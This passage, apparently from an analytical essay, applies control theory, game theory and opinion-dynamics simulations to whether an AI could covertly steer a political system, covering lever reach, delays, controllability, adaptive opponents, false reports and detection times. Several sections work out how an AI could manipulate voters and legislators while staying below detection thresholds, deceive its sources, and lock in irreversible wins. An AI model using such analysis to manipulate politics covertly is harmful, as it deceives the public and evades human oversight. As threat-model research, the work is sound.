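A policy whose effects are as large as the fluctuations it is meant to offset reduces the variance only if the correlation between the two is below −0.5. At −0.5 the policy leaves the variance unchanged, at −0.3 it raises it by 40%, and with random timing it doubles it. A policy half as large needs a correlation below only −0.25. A policy more than twice as large as the fluctuations increases the variance whatever its timing, because it would need a correlation below −1, which is impossible.

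A policy reduces the variance most when its size is −ρ times that of the fluctuations, which leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance. At that size, it removes 81% of the variance if the correlation ρ is −0.9, but only 25% if ρ is −0.5. In the second case, the best size is half that of the fluctuations. A controller with poor timing should therefore make small interventions, even if it can make large ones.

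Delay weakens the correlation. Suppose opinion swings in a regular four-year cycle, and a policy follows the same pattern in the opposite direction, but late. If the policy is as strong as the swing, it helps only when it is less than eight months late, which is a sixth of a cycle. At half that strength, it helps only when it is less than about ten months late. If it is a year late, it does harm at any strength.

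Friedman concluded that the money supply should grow at a steady, known rate. The condition doesn't require that, because it doesn't determine how well policy can be timed. Garbade (1975), in *Discretion in the Choice of Macroeconomic Policies*, calculated significant gains from feedback over fixed settings, while Bordo and Schwartz report some simulations that favored feedback and others that favored fixed settings. The condition applies only to fluctuations that would stay within bounds without any policy. If deviations grow without limit, even a poor correction may be better than none.

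An observer also cannot test the condition simply by comparing a controller's actions with what happens next. In Peston's model, the best policy is uncorrelated with the next period's outcome, because it cancels everything predictable and leaves only new shocks. Worse policies can produce a positive or a negative correlation, whether they help or harm. An analyst who looked for covert steering of a political system by correlating an AI's donations or messages with later changes in support might therefore find no correlation when the steering was working best.

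### Decisions that allow no correction

Feedback corrects mistakes after they happen, but an election, a final court ruling or a coup leaves no chance to do so. The last observation the controller can act on before such an event is therefore the one that matters.

In an invented example, a campaign tries to hold a five-point lead until election day. Deviations from that lead double each month unless corrected, and the typical monthly shock is one point. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, a campaign with no delay is almost certain to win. It loses about 1% of the time if its information is one month late, 14% if it is two months late, and 29% if it is three months late. The same campaign could have an excellent average record over many months and still lose, because the election depends on the deviation on one day.

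The risk adds up when a plan needs several such decisions to go the right way. If each has a 14% chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 22%. The argument from chaos is therefore somewhat stronger against a plan that depends on many irreversible events, because an AI can't correct them afterwards.

Few political decisions are completely irreversible, however. A legislature can repeal a law, and voters can remove a government at the next election, but the feedback loop then has a delay of years. Some actors can also choose when a vote is held. A party leader who controls the timetable can delay a vote until the tally looks safe, much as the chaos controllers waited for the system to come close to their target. An actor without that power has to take opinion as it stands on the day.

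Irreversibility can also help whoever is steering. A favourable ruling or appointment stays in place without further effort, so an actor who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If it makes one attempt a year, each with an independent 10% chance of success, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once within ten years.

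## Mathematical results on how many levers are needed, and how strong

A controller with perfect, instant information can still fail because its levers are weak, few or unreliable. The effect of weak levers is the easiest to calculate.

### The point of no return

In the equation x(next) = a · x + u + w, suppose that the action u can't exceed a size U in either direction. U is then the lever's reach. Without shocks, a deviation x becomes a · x after one step, and a full-strength push reduces that to a · x − U. The result is smaller than x only if

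x < U / (a − 1)

A deviation above this limit keeps growing even with the lever at full strength.

Suppose deviations in support for a measure grow by a factor of 1.3 a month, and a campaign can move support by at most 3 points a month. The campaign can then reverse only deviations below a limit of 3/0.3, or 10 points. A deviation of 9 points shrinks slowly at first, to 8.7, 8.3 and 7.8, and reaches zero in the ninth month. A deviation of 11 points grows to 11.3, 11.7 and 12.2, and passes 20 by the ninth month, even though the campaign makes its maximum effort every month.

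Acting early takes less pushing for the same reason. A campaign that notices a one-point deviation at once can cancel it with a single push of 1.3 points. If it waits eight months, the deviation grows to 8.2 points, and removing it takes a total of 19.4 points of pushing over seven months, about 15 times as much. After nine months, the deviation is past the limit.

Doubling a lever's reach doubles the largest deviation it can correct, but gives the campaign only 2.6 more months to respond, because deviations double in that time at this growth rate. Ten times the reach adds just under nine months. Delay reduces the time available. If pushes take effect three months late, the campaign has to respond before the deviation passes 4.6 points instead of 10.

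Shocks raise the reach that a controller needs. If no shock is larger than W, a reach of a · W is just enough to hold the system, because each shock has grown by a factor of a before the controller can cancel it. If shocks have no maximum, then whatever the controller's reach, a shock eventually carries the system past the limit, and only a shock in the other direction can bring it back. *Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* (2013) shows that with limited actions, unlimited shocks and growing deviations, no policy can guarantee that large deviations shrink on average by a fixed proportion at each step. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves that even without shocks, a controller of limited strength cannot steadily bring an unstable system back from every starting point.

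Lemay's *Recoverable and reachable zones for control systems with linear plants* (1964) defined the region from which a controller with limited actions can still recover. Stein's *Respect the unstable* (2003) says that inadequate control of unstable machines has killed people.

A system whose deviations fade by themselves has no point of no return, but the lever's reach limits how far a controller can hold it from its natural level. The maximum distance is U/(1 − a), where U is the lever's reach and a is the growth factor. With a growth factor of 0.5 and a reach of 3 points a month, a campaign can hold support at most 6 points above its natural level.

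### As many levers as targets

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. In an invented example, a campaign wants to raise support for a bill by four points among urban members and leave rural support unchanged. Each unit of a transport pledge raises urban support by two points and lowers rural support by one, so the pledge can't meet both targets alone. If each unit of a second pledge raises support by one point in both groups, one and a third units of each pledge meet both targets exactly.

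How strongly the campaign must use the pledges depends on how independent their effects are. Suppose the second pledge instead adds two urban points and loses 0.9 rural points, almost the same as the first. Hitting both targets would then require 20 units of the second pledge and minus 18 of the first, so the campaign would have to argue strongly against its own first pledge.

The same rule holds for feedback. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) explains that to hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities. But the rule applies to exact values, and "at least 51 votes" is only a minimum. One popular amendment might win both those votes and the president's consent. An actor that wants to set the exact wording of ten disputed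 clauses has a much harder task than one that only wants the bill to pass.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control in machines and living things, found a similar limit that depends on how many different responses a controller has, rather than on what it can observe, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. His law of requisite variety (1956) says that a controller needs enough responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Suppose that members of a parliament have twelve possible objections to a bill, and each concession satisfies only one of them. A controller that can offer three concessions can deal with at most three of the objections, however accurately it identifies them. It could deal with more if some concessions satisfied several objections at once.

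### One lever, two factions

A single lever can sometimes bring several quantities to chosen values at the same moment, even if it can't hold them there. The engineer Rudolf Kalman devised the standard test for this in the early 1960s. For a system with two variables, let B list how much a push on the lever immediately changes each variable, and let A be the matrix (table of numbers) that describes how the system changes in one step. AB is then the push's effect one step later. The system is controllable if B and AB point in different directions, because the controller can then combine an earlier push with a later one to produce any change in the two variables.

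*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) uses the example of balancing a stick on the palm. The state has two variables, the position and speed of the stick's top, and the hand is the only lever. Moving the hand first changes the speed, an effect written as B = (0, −g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. The speed then changes the position, an effect written as AB = (−g/L, 0). Neither effect is a multiple of the other, so one hand is enough to control both variables.

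Now suppose that two factions in a parliament respond equally to the same message, u:

x₁(next) = 1.3 · x₁ + u

x₂(next) = 1.3 · x₂ + u

Here B is (1, 1) and AB is (1.3, 1.3), which points in the same direction, so the system fails the test. Whatever the campaign says, it moves both factions by the same amount, and the gap between them grows by 30% a month.

If the second faction's growth factor is 1.2 instead, AB is (1.3, 1.2) and the system passes the test. Suppose the first faction is one point above its target and the second is one point below. To bring both to their targets in two months, the campaign must first push support down by 31.3 points, which leaves the factions 30 and 32.5 points below target. A month later both gaps have grown to 39 points, and an upward push of 39 points closes them. With a separate lever for each faction, the campaign could reach both targets in one month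 by pushing the first faction down 1.3 points and the second up 1.2.

Allowing more time makes the required pushes much smaller. With no deadline, no push is larger than about four points in the plan that minimises the sum of the squared pushes. But support in the second faction still falls almost ten points below its target on the way.

### How many people must a controller reach?

In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási applied Kalman's idea to large networks. A network consists of nodes, such as people, and links that show who influences whom. They wanted the smallest number of "driver nodes", the nodes that a controller must push separately to steer the whole network. Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which researchers rarely know, but Liu and colleagues found a method that uses only the pattern of links. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017),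 in *Controlling complex policy problems*, describe how it works:

1. Find the largest possible set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node.
2. Mark every node at which one of these links ends. The controller can steer these nodes through the network.
3. Count the nodes without a mark. Each of them needs a lever of its own. If every node has a mark, one lever is enough.

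In a chain of ten people, each of whom influences the next, the set contains nine links, so the controller has to push only the first person. If one leader influences nine followers directly, the set can contain only one link, and the controller has to push nine of the ten people. The leader's message reaches all the followers in the same way, so it can't move them independently.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links each node has, and that in unevenly connected networks, driver nodes are often a large share of all nodes. Schoenenberger and Tanase applied the method to World Dynamics, a 1971 computer model of population, capital, resources and pollution. They found that a controller needs to drive "only" 34 of its 64 variables. That is more than half, which would be a lot to control in the real world, and one of the variables the controller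 must always drive is the amount of land, which is hard to change.

Cowan and colleagues replied that the result depends on an assumption about the nodes. In Liu and colleagues' model, a node that nothing influences never changes unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real nodes usually change on their own, as when neurons return to rest or molecules decay. Once every node has such dynamics, the method always finds that one input is enough. The proof resembles the two-faction example. If a single input acts directly on every node and each node fades at a different rate, the system passes Kalman's test for almost any link strengths. The input can also act directly on only some of the nodes, as long as its influence can spread to the rest.

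Cowan and colleagues called this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and used it to argue that the method addresses the wrong question. Almost every system is controllable in the mathematical sense, so it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, like the two factions with growth factors of 1.3 and 1.2. Cowan and colleagues also conceded that the original assumption may be reasonable when a controller acts much faster than the nodes change by themselves. A three-week campaign to change opinions that would otherwise last for years fits that description, so the larger number of levers may be the better guide there.

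Later calculations showed that controlling a network through few nodes can take a great deal of effort, measured as the squared size of the pushes, added up over time. *Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) studied networks with a single driver node and found that some changes take vastly more effort than others. When time is short, halving it only doubles the effort for the easiest change. In one simulated network of 20 nodes, the effort for the most difficult change varied inversely with about the 36th power of the time allowed, so halving the time would multiply the effort by about 70 billion. Pushing the best-connected node doesn't necessarily help, because it tends to move the others together when the controller wants to move them separately.

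*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) attributes the effort needed to the length of the chains through which a push has to travel. Fewer driver nodes mean longer chains, and the effort grows exponentially with length. Of the 18 real networks tested, 15 could not be controlled in practice with the minimum set of driver nodes. Adding driver nodes made all but one of the 18 controllable in practice. In a simple chain, one extra driver node near the middle reduced the effort by nearly seven orders of magnitude. The paper is a preprint that three journals rejected, and its test of practicality depends partly on how precisely a computer can calculate the pushes. But a political actor has far less precise information than that computer.

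"Few levers suffice" therefore means that a controller with an exact model, enough time and no limit on the strength of its pushes could bring the system to any state, though it might need large pushes and the system might not stay there. Liu and Barabási note that full control normally requires knowing the network's structure, the laws by which its parts interact and the precise strength of each interaction, and that researchers can't yet obtain all of these for most complex systems.

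But a political actor rarely needs full control. *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information* (Cremonini and Casamassima, 2018) argues that full controllability of a social network is often unnecessary, because moving the network onto a better path is enough. The paper adds that controllability isn't sufficient either, because a controller may be unable to reach the best driver nodes. Celebrities, for example, charge for their influence, and it may be cheaper to reach many ordinary users. An AI that wants 51 votes needs to know how many members it has to move, and by how much. Results on steering a whole network to an arbitrary state are little help with that.

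### Levers that don't always work

Even a strong lever may have unpredictable effects, as advertisements do. Suppose that deviations double at each step and one unit of pushing has an effect b, which varies at random around an average of 1 with variance σ²:

x(next) = 2x + b · u + w

The controller sees x exactly but learns b only after it has acted. If it always pushes in proportion to the deviation, u = −k · x, each step multiplies the average squared deviation by

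(2 − k)² + k²σ²

before the new shock adds to it. The first term is the error that an average push would leave, and the second comes from the lever's unreliability. The best choice is k = 2/(1 + σ²), which makes the multiplier 4σ²/(1 + σ²). This is below 1 only if σ² is below 1/3. Once the variance passes 1/3, no rule of this kind keeps the average squared deviation within bounds.

A lever that does nothing a quarter of the time, and works equally well the rest of the time, is exactly at this threshold, which matches the earlier limit for missing reports. For any growth factor a above 1, the variance has to be below 1/(a² − 1), so slower growth allows less reliable levers. At a growth factor of 1.3, the threshold is 1.45, and a controller could succeed even with a lever that backfires about a fifth of the time.

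Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, express the limit in bits. With an average effect μ, a lever can remove at most

½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²)

bits of uncertainty per step, by the standard of average squared deviations, and this has to exceed log₂(a). They prove that no more complicated rule can beat a simple proportional one at this threshold, so a cleverer choice of pushes won't rescue a controller whose lever is too unreliable. It has to find a better lever or predict the effect of each push in advance. Prediction can be very valuable here. When a lever is so erratic that it is almost as likely to backfire as to work, one bit of advance information about its direction can raise the capacity by more than one bit, if the controller only has to keep typical deviations within bounds.

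Keeping typical deviations bounded is generally easier than keeping the average squared deviation bounded, because a few extreme failures can make the average infinite even when most runs go well. In one of Ranade and Sahai's examples, a lever with normally distributed effects keeps the average squared deviation bounded for growth factors up to 4, and typical deviations bounded for factors up to almost 8. This weaker goal may be good enough for fundraising, but not for an election decided on a single day.

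The economist William Brainard argued for caution with uncertain levers in 1967. If a policymaker wants to close a gap and knows the policy's effect only roughly, the best push is smaller than the one that would close the gap on average. The right fraction of that full correction is μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ is the average effect and σ is its standard deviation. The feedback rule above uses the same fraction. If σ is half of μ, the policymaker should make 80% of the full correction. In the doubling system, an 80% correction keeps the average squared deviation at five times the variance of the shocks. The average squared deviation grows without limit if the policymaker makes the full correction, or 60% of it or less.

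Brainard also showed that uncertainty is a reason to use several levers for a single target. If two levers are equally unreliable but their errors are independent, splitting each push evenly between them halves the variance. The doubling system then tolerates a variance of 2/3 in each lever instead of 1/3. The benefit disappears if the same scandal would ruin both levers.

### Learning what a lever does

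All of these rules require the controller to know the lever's average effect, and the only direct way to learn it is to use the lever and observe the result. If monthly shocks to support are typically one point, the effect of a one-point push is hard to distinguish from chance, and estimating it to within a typical error of 25% takes 16 monthly trials. A four-point push gives the same accuracy in one month, but does four times as much damage if the lever backfires.

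A controller also learns little from routine feedback. If it always follows u = −k · x, it observes only the combined factor a − k · b, so it can't separate the growth of the deviation from the effect of its own pushes. With k = 1.6, a growth factor of 2 and a lever effect of 1 produce a combined factor of 0.4, but so do a growth factor of 1.2 and an effect of 0.5. To tell these cases apart, the controller has to push harder or more gently than seems best, which worsens control while it learns.

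Trials can run in parallel if the lever works on many separate people. A campaign could test a message in 16 similar districts at once and have its answer in a month. A party can't do that with a threat to leave a coalition, because it can make the threat only a few times before the other parties stop believing it.

The trials also leave evidence. A senator who turns down a bribe gives the briber information about that lever, but can also report the bribe to the police. Anyone who knows when the pushes took place can measure their effect as accurately as the controller can. This is harder for an opponent who doesn't know the timing, but the large pushes that teach the controller fastest are also easier to notice. Cremonini and Casamassima point out that people judge attempts to control them, and may react if the attempts seem unfair or oppressive.

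## Game-theoretic results on opponents who adapt

The shocks in the calculations so far arrived by chance, but an opponent can choose the worst moment. Suppose a campaign has a five-point lead in a twelve-month race and can repair any damage within a month. A scandal that cuts the lead by six points and breaks in a random month changes the result only if it breaks in the last month, a one-in-twelve chance. A rival who has the story can always publish it in the last month. The rival may do better to publish on the first day if the campaign never looks at the polls, because uncorrected damage then has the longest time to grow.

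### A lever on the other side

The one-variable model needs one more term:

x(next) = a · x + u + v

Here v is the opponent's push, which can't exceed V in either direction. If the opponent pushes x away from the target at full strength while the controller pushes it back with its full reach U, x becomes a · x + V − U. That is smaller than x only if

x < (U − V) / (a − 1)

In the earlier example, a campaign with a reach of 3 points a month and a growth factor of 1.3 could reverse any deviation below 10 points. An opponent with a reach of 2 points lowers that limit to 3.3, and one with a reach of 3 lowers it to zero. When both sides are equally fast and well informed, the size of the deviation the controller can reverse depends on the difference in reach.

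The controller needs a reach of a · V to hold the system against every possible opponent, the same as it needs against random shocks of limited size. A controller that could see each push in advance and counter it in the same month would need only V. If its information arrives d months late, it needs V · a^(d+1).

Delay does more harm against an opponent than against chance. Random shocks partly cancel out, but an opponent can push in the same direction throughout the delay, so the unseen pushes add up to V(1 + a + … + a^d). The table compares the two cases for a growth factor of 1.3 a month, with shocks and pushes of one point.

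| Information late by | Typical deviation from random shocks | Deviation an opponent can force | Reach needed against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 17.6 | 6.3 |

At this growth rate, getting information three months sooner helps as much as having 2.2 times the reach. If deviations grew by only 2% a month, it would help as much as having 6% more reach.

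An opponent that only wants to disrupt the system needs very little intelligence. If the controller's reach is less than the figure in the last column, the opponent can choose the direction of each push by tossing a coin, and an unlucky run of tosses will eventually carry the system to a point from which the controller can't bring it back.

### Why the best play is random

Opponents can also choose where to concentrate their effort. In a Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, two sides simultaneously divide their resources among several contests, and whichever side spends more on a contest wins it. Suppose two campaigns each have 100 hours to spend on three undecided members of parliament, and each needs to win over two of them. One campaign plans to spend 34, 33 and 33 hours. If the other campaign knows this, it can ignore the first member, spend 34 hours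 on each of the others, and win with 68 hours.

No other fixed plan does better, because the rival can always give up the member who gets the most attention, and the other two then get at most 66 hours combined. Knowing the plan is therefore worth about a third of the budget to the rival.

To avoid this, a campaign can draw its plan at random from a suitably weighted list of plans. Because the two sides are in the same position, there is a list that guarantees at least an even result on average (counting a draw as half a win), even if the rival knows the list. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, note that a random strategy can be the best one in a game, while a fixed strategy is always good enough against nature. If a human used dice to draw from the right list and kept the result secret, a superintelligence couldn't win more than half the time on average.

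Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, study rivals who divide fixed budgets across a social network. Their fast method for finding a good response came within 7% of slower methods' results in less than a tenth of the time. Such speed helps against a rival whose plan is known, but it can't reveal which plan a rival will choose at random.

The odds are worse for an actor that has to win every contest. Suppose a bill needs the consent of three veto players. A hostile lobbyist can approach one of them, and wins that player over unless the steerer has placed an adviser there. The steerer has two advisers. If the lobbyist can predict where they will be, the steerer always loses. If the steerer places them at random, it loses a third of the time, despite having twice the lobbyist's resources. It can avoid ever losing only by finding out which veto player the lobbyist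 will approach.

### False reports

An opponent with no lever of its own can still move support by distorting the report the controller relies on. Suppose support is on target, but the opponent makes the report f points too high. A controller that trusts the report pushes by −a · f, where a is the growth factor, and so moves support off target. With a growth factor of 1.3 and a report 4 points too high, the campaign might move staff elsewhere and lose 5.2 points of support it already had.

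Hiding a real deviation can do more damage. If every report reads "on target", a small deviation can become irreversible before the campaign responds.

The usual defence is to compare several sensors. If five sensors each measure the state exactly and at most two are replaced with false reports, at least three will agree on the truth. If three are false, they can all report the same wrong state, and no controller, however intelligent, can identify it as wrong from the reports alone. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) works out how many false sensors more complicated systems can tolerate. It also proves that no feedback rule, however clever, can stabilise a system despite attacks on its sensors unless the sensor reports contain enough information to work out the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of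 Noise* (2015) shows that even a controller that knew which sensors were false might learn nothing from them and have to rely on the rest.

In politics, an AI could check its sources against how members eventually vote, but a member who plans to deceive it only once can be honest until then. The AI can deceive its opponents in the same way.

### People who learn the rule

Voters and legislators can adapt without being opponents. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised using statistical models of past data to predict a new policy's effects. The numbers in these models summarise people's decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes.

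His best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at first whether demand for their product has risen or all prices have, so they produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose they expect 2% inflation and produce an extra 0.5% for each percentage point above that. Past data will then show output 1% above normal in years of 4% inflation. But if a government holds inflation at 4% to get the extra output, sellers come to expect 4%, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

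In Lucas's model, the response to a surprise is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual products' relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. If surprises in the general price level then become twice as large, σ² quadruples and the fraction falls to a fifth. A government that often surprises people therefore gets a smaller response to a surprise of any given size. This may limit how much a side can use the random play that protects it in a Blotto game, since an audience that gets erratic messages can learn to ignore them.

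Goodhart's law describes a similar problem with sensors. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the paper's example, a bank lends according to credit scores, so applicants open credit cards just to raise their scores. If an AI measured a district's opinion by the number of calls to its representative, and rewarded districts that called often, the representative would soon get many calls that were poor evidence of opinion.

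People also respond to policies they merely expect. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a government that would prefer nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there, its best response is to protect them with dams. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It would have done better to ban building in advance. An AI that won back every wavering member with a concession would have the same problem, because members would learn to waver to get concessions.

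Kydland and Prescott concluded from this that control theory can't be applied to economic planning when people form rational expectations, even if those people can only partly predict policy. That conclusion is too strong for the feedback considered here, which may only need to work well enough to win a vote. Lucas accepted that forecasters who keep re-estimating their models can predict the next few quarters well. Kydland and Prescott found that repeated re-estimation usually settled on one policy, though a worse one than the best available rule. In some of their examples the policy didn't settle, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

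More recent work on "performative prediction", where predictions change the behaviour they predict, gives conditions for this process to settle. Roughly, each change of strategy must provoke a response that calls for a smaller change next time. The strategy settles if each change is half as large as the last, but not if each is 1.2 times as large. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that yes-or-no decisions can also alternate forever. For instance, a campaign might visit a town whenever its residents seem persuadable, but if the visits make them resistant until the visits stop, the campaign will keep stopping and restarting.

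### How soon opponents catch up

Opponents have to notice the steering before they can respond. Suppose opinion normally changes at random by about one point a month, with no trend, and an AI adds a steady push of half a point a month. By the usual statistical standard, an observer needs about 16 months to distinguish the trend from chance, and by then the AI has moved opinion 8 points. With a push of a quarter of a point, the observer needs 64 months, and the AI moves opinion 16 points. A weaker push moves opinion further before anyone can detect it this way, but it is far too slow for a vote three weeks away.

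Observers who pool their data can notice the AI's influence much sooner. If the AI applies the half-point push in 100 districts whose random changes are unrelated, observers can detect it in the combined figures within the first month. But opponents may not pool their data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies users who try to steer a learning system by changing the data they give it. Such users have usually split into groups with different sizes and strategies, even when they shared an overall aim.

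Secrecy also makes people's responses harder for the AI to predict. Lucas argued that people learn of an unannounced policy only gradually, and may perceive it only as extra noise, so policymakers can't predict how they will respond. He called the hope that responses will come slowly "both false and misleading", because some are immediate. A tax surcharge that people know is temporary, for example, immediately changes how much they spend out of their remaining income. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must tell citizens what the policy is, which an AI steering covertly can't do.

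*A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) analyses a pursuit game in which players reveal their own position each time they observe their opponent. Less manoeuvrable players in this game prefer to stay hidden. An AI with little influence over a political system might therefore have the most reason not to collect early information, even though it needs that information most.

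If the AI learns faster than its opponents, it may stay ahead of them, but its speed can also make it easy for them to steer. Zrnic and colleagues describe drivers for a ride-sharing platform who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log back on. The drivers can rely on this reaction because the algorithm adapts much faster than they do. In their model, the slower side leads and the faster side follows. Only the faster side can choose to switch roles, by slowing down. Following is better in a Blotto game, where the follower sees the other side's plan, but in the flood plain example the government does better to lead by committing itself to a rule.

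### When both sides have AI

If humans would have AI tools too, as Barak and Edelman claim, any advantage from speed could be temporary. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models two rival elites that take turns in government. Each needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change public opinion. An elite can protect its policy by building a majority so large that its rival won't find reversing the policy worth the expense.

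The size of that majority depends on the cost of persuasion. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the change in support. If moving the entire public to the other side would cost 100 times what the policy is worth to the rival, 60% support is enough to deter the rival. If it would cost 10 times the policy's worth, the elite needs 82%, and if it would cost less than 4 times, even unanimous support isn't enough. When persuasion costs both sides little, neither can lock in its policy. But the public doesn't regain control, because each government can still move opinion to suit itself. The model leaves out any resistance from the public.

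Competition could help people more directly if they could consult several AIs. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a different company's drugs. They prove that, under certain conditions, competition gives the doctor results about as good as an unbiased adviser would. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' goals approximately matches the doctor's. If every AI favoured giving more power to AI systems, no combination would remove that bias.

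Defenders also need a chance to use their AI. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests an AI that privately warns a person about possible manipulation in a conversation, which it can only do if it has access to that conversation. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) models a defender that is heavily penalized for extreme messages because it has to remain neutral. Under these constraints, the defender would have less reach than its opponent even if their AIs were equally capable.

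*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When defenders had to keep their services running, the difference between the two sides' success rates was not statistically significant, which is weak evidence that the rates were equal. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that such a balance depends on defenders investing in defence.

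*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much additional AI helps each side. In its model, the attacker's relative gain is proportional to

N^ρ / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where N is the number of targets, ρ measures how much the defender's information thins out as targets multiply, and γ measures how much a signal from one target helps to protect the others. If ρ is 0.5 and signals don't help elsewhere, going from one target to 100 multiplies the attacker's relative gain by ten. If γ is only 0.1, it falls slightly instead. A legislature whose members report suspicious approaches to one another might benefit in the same way, although nobody has measured these quantities for politics.

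AI speed alone guarantees neither a lasting advantage for the AI nor a return to balance. An AI keeps its advantage if deviations grow substantially in the time its opponents take to respond, if those opponents can't detect it or pool what they know, and if they can't obtain comparable AI. If they can obtain it, differences in reach matter more, and much of that reach comes from money, public office and legal powers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, in which case unequal access would tip the balance again. Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the AI used it to win something irreversible, such as a judge's appointment for life.

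## Simulations of steered opinion

Researchers have also simulated publics and tried to steer their opinions. In the simulations described here, they write the rule by which opinions change, the steerer sees every opinion exactly, and nobody resists. The results therefore show what follows from that rule, and real people may change their minds differently. But a simulated public has many opinions that influence one another, which creates difficulties that a one-variable equation can't show.

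### The campaign problem

In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) study a puzzle they call the campaign problem. Eleven voters hold opinions between 0 and 1, which could stand for positions from left to right. The opinions start evenly spaced, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. In each period, every voter moves to the average of their own opinion and all others within 0.15 of it. This rule is called bounded confidence.

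A strategist announces one opinion per period, sincere or not, and the voters treat it like anyone else's. The campaign lasts at most ten periods, and then each voter chooses the nearest of three parties, which stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The strategist works for the middle party and so wants as many voters as possible to end up between 0.375 and 0.625.

Without a strategist, the voters settle within seven periods into three groups: four near 0.2, three at 0.5 and four near 0.8. The middle party gets three votes.

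To win a fourth vote, the strategist can start by announcing 0.45. The voter at 0.3 then averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, and moves to 0.3375. Next the strategist announces 0.4875, exactly 0.15 above that voter, who moves to 0.385 and is now in the target range. If the strategist announced 0.4876 instead, the voter would ignore it and move only to 0.359. Aiming a little low is much safer, since announcing 0.4775 still moves the voter to 0.383.

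The strategist can move voters less as their opinions converge. Its first announcement moves the voter at 0.3 by 0.0375, because it is one of four opinions that voter takes into account. Once all eleven voters agree, it is one of twelve and can move them by at most 0.0125 a period. A campaign that unites the voters too early around the wrong opinion may therefore not have time to move them.

### Why such a small problem is hard

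Hegselmann and colleagues picked these numbers in a research seminar because they looked simple, and expected to solve the problem quickly. They still don't know the best possible result for campaigns of seven, eight or nine periods.

| Length of campaign | Most votes the strategist can win |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 3 |
| 2 periods | 4 |
| 3 periods | 5 |
| 4 to 6 periods | 6 |
| 7 to 9 periods | between 8 and 11 |
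| 10 periods | 11 |

Proving that six periods allow no more than six votes took a computer almost 33 hours. The difficulty comes from the cut-off at 0.15. A tiny change in one announcement can put a voter in or out of range, which changes whom that voter influences next. Having more periods can also reduce the number of votes won. In one randomly generated public, the best plan found for two periods won five votes, while the best found for three periods won three.

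The cut-off also makes plans fragile. Hegselmann and colleagues found a ten-period plan that seemed to win ten votes, but the computer's rounding errors had put some voters on the wrong side of the cut-off. When they repeated the calculation with exact fractions, the plan won four. They point out that errors in observing voters could do the same damage, and polling errors are far larger than rounding errors.

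Good plans were easier to find than provably best ones, but only with a method designed for this problem. In each period, this method lets the strategist either announce 0.5 or pull one voter towards the middle as hard as the cut-off allows. That leaves 12 options per period, or about 62 billion ten-period plans, and the best of these wins all eleven votes. With four periods, the best plan the method finds wins only five votes, but it wins the sixth if the strategist announces opinions a millionth short of the cut-off. A general-purpose method, which started with 500 random plans and kept and recombined the better ones for 250 rounds, never found a plan that won more than nine votes, even after careful tuning.

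### Short forecasts in the campaign problem

One of the methods comes close to the closed-loop steering that critics of the argument from chaos have in mind. The strategist works out the best plan for the next few periods, makes only the first announcement, then looks at the voters again and makes a new plan. The party won six votes when the strategist looked three periods ahead and eight when it looked four or five ahead, compared with three votes without a strategist. But the plan that wins all eleven votes must include steps that look like mistakes to a strategist looking only five periods ahead.

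This comparison is somewhat biased against feedback. The model has no random shocks, so observing the voters again adds no information to an exact forecast. If random shocks also affected public opinion, a fixed ten-period plan would lose some of its advantage.

Without a deadline, the strategist needs no forecast at all. Hegselmann and colleagues prove this for cases where the starting opinions and the target are not too close to the ends of the scale. The strategist only has to follow a simple rule:

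1. Find the lowest opinion, and announce one exactly 0.15 above it. Repeat until all the voters are within 0.15 of one another.
2. Announce the midpoint between the highest and the lowest, so that everyone agrees.
3. Lead the whole group to the target in small steps.

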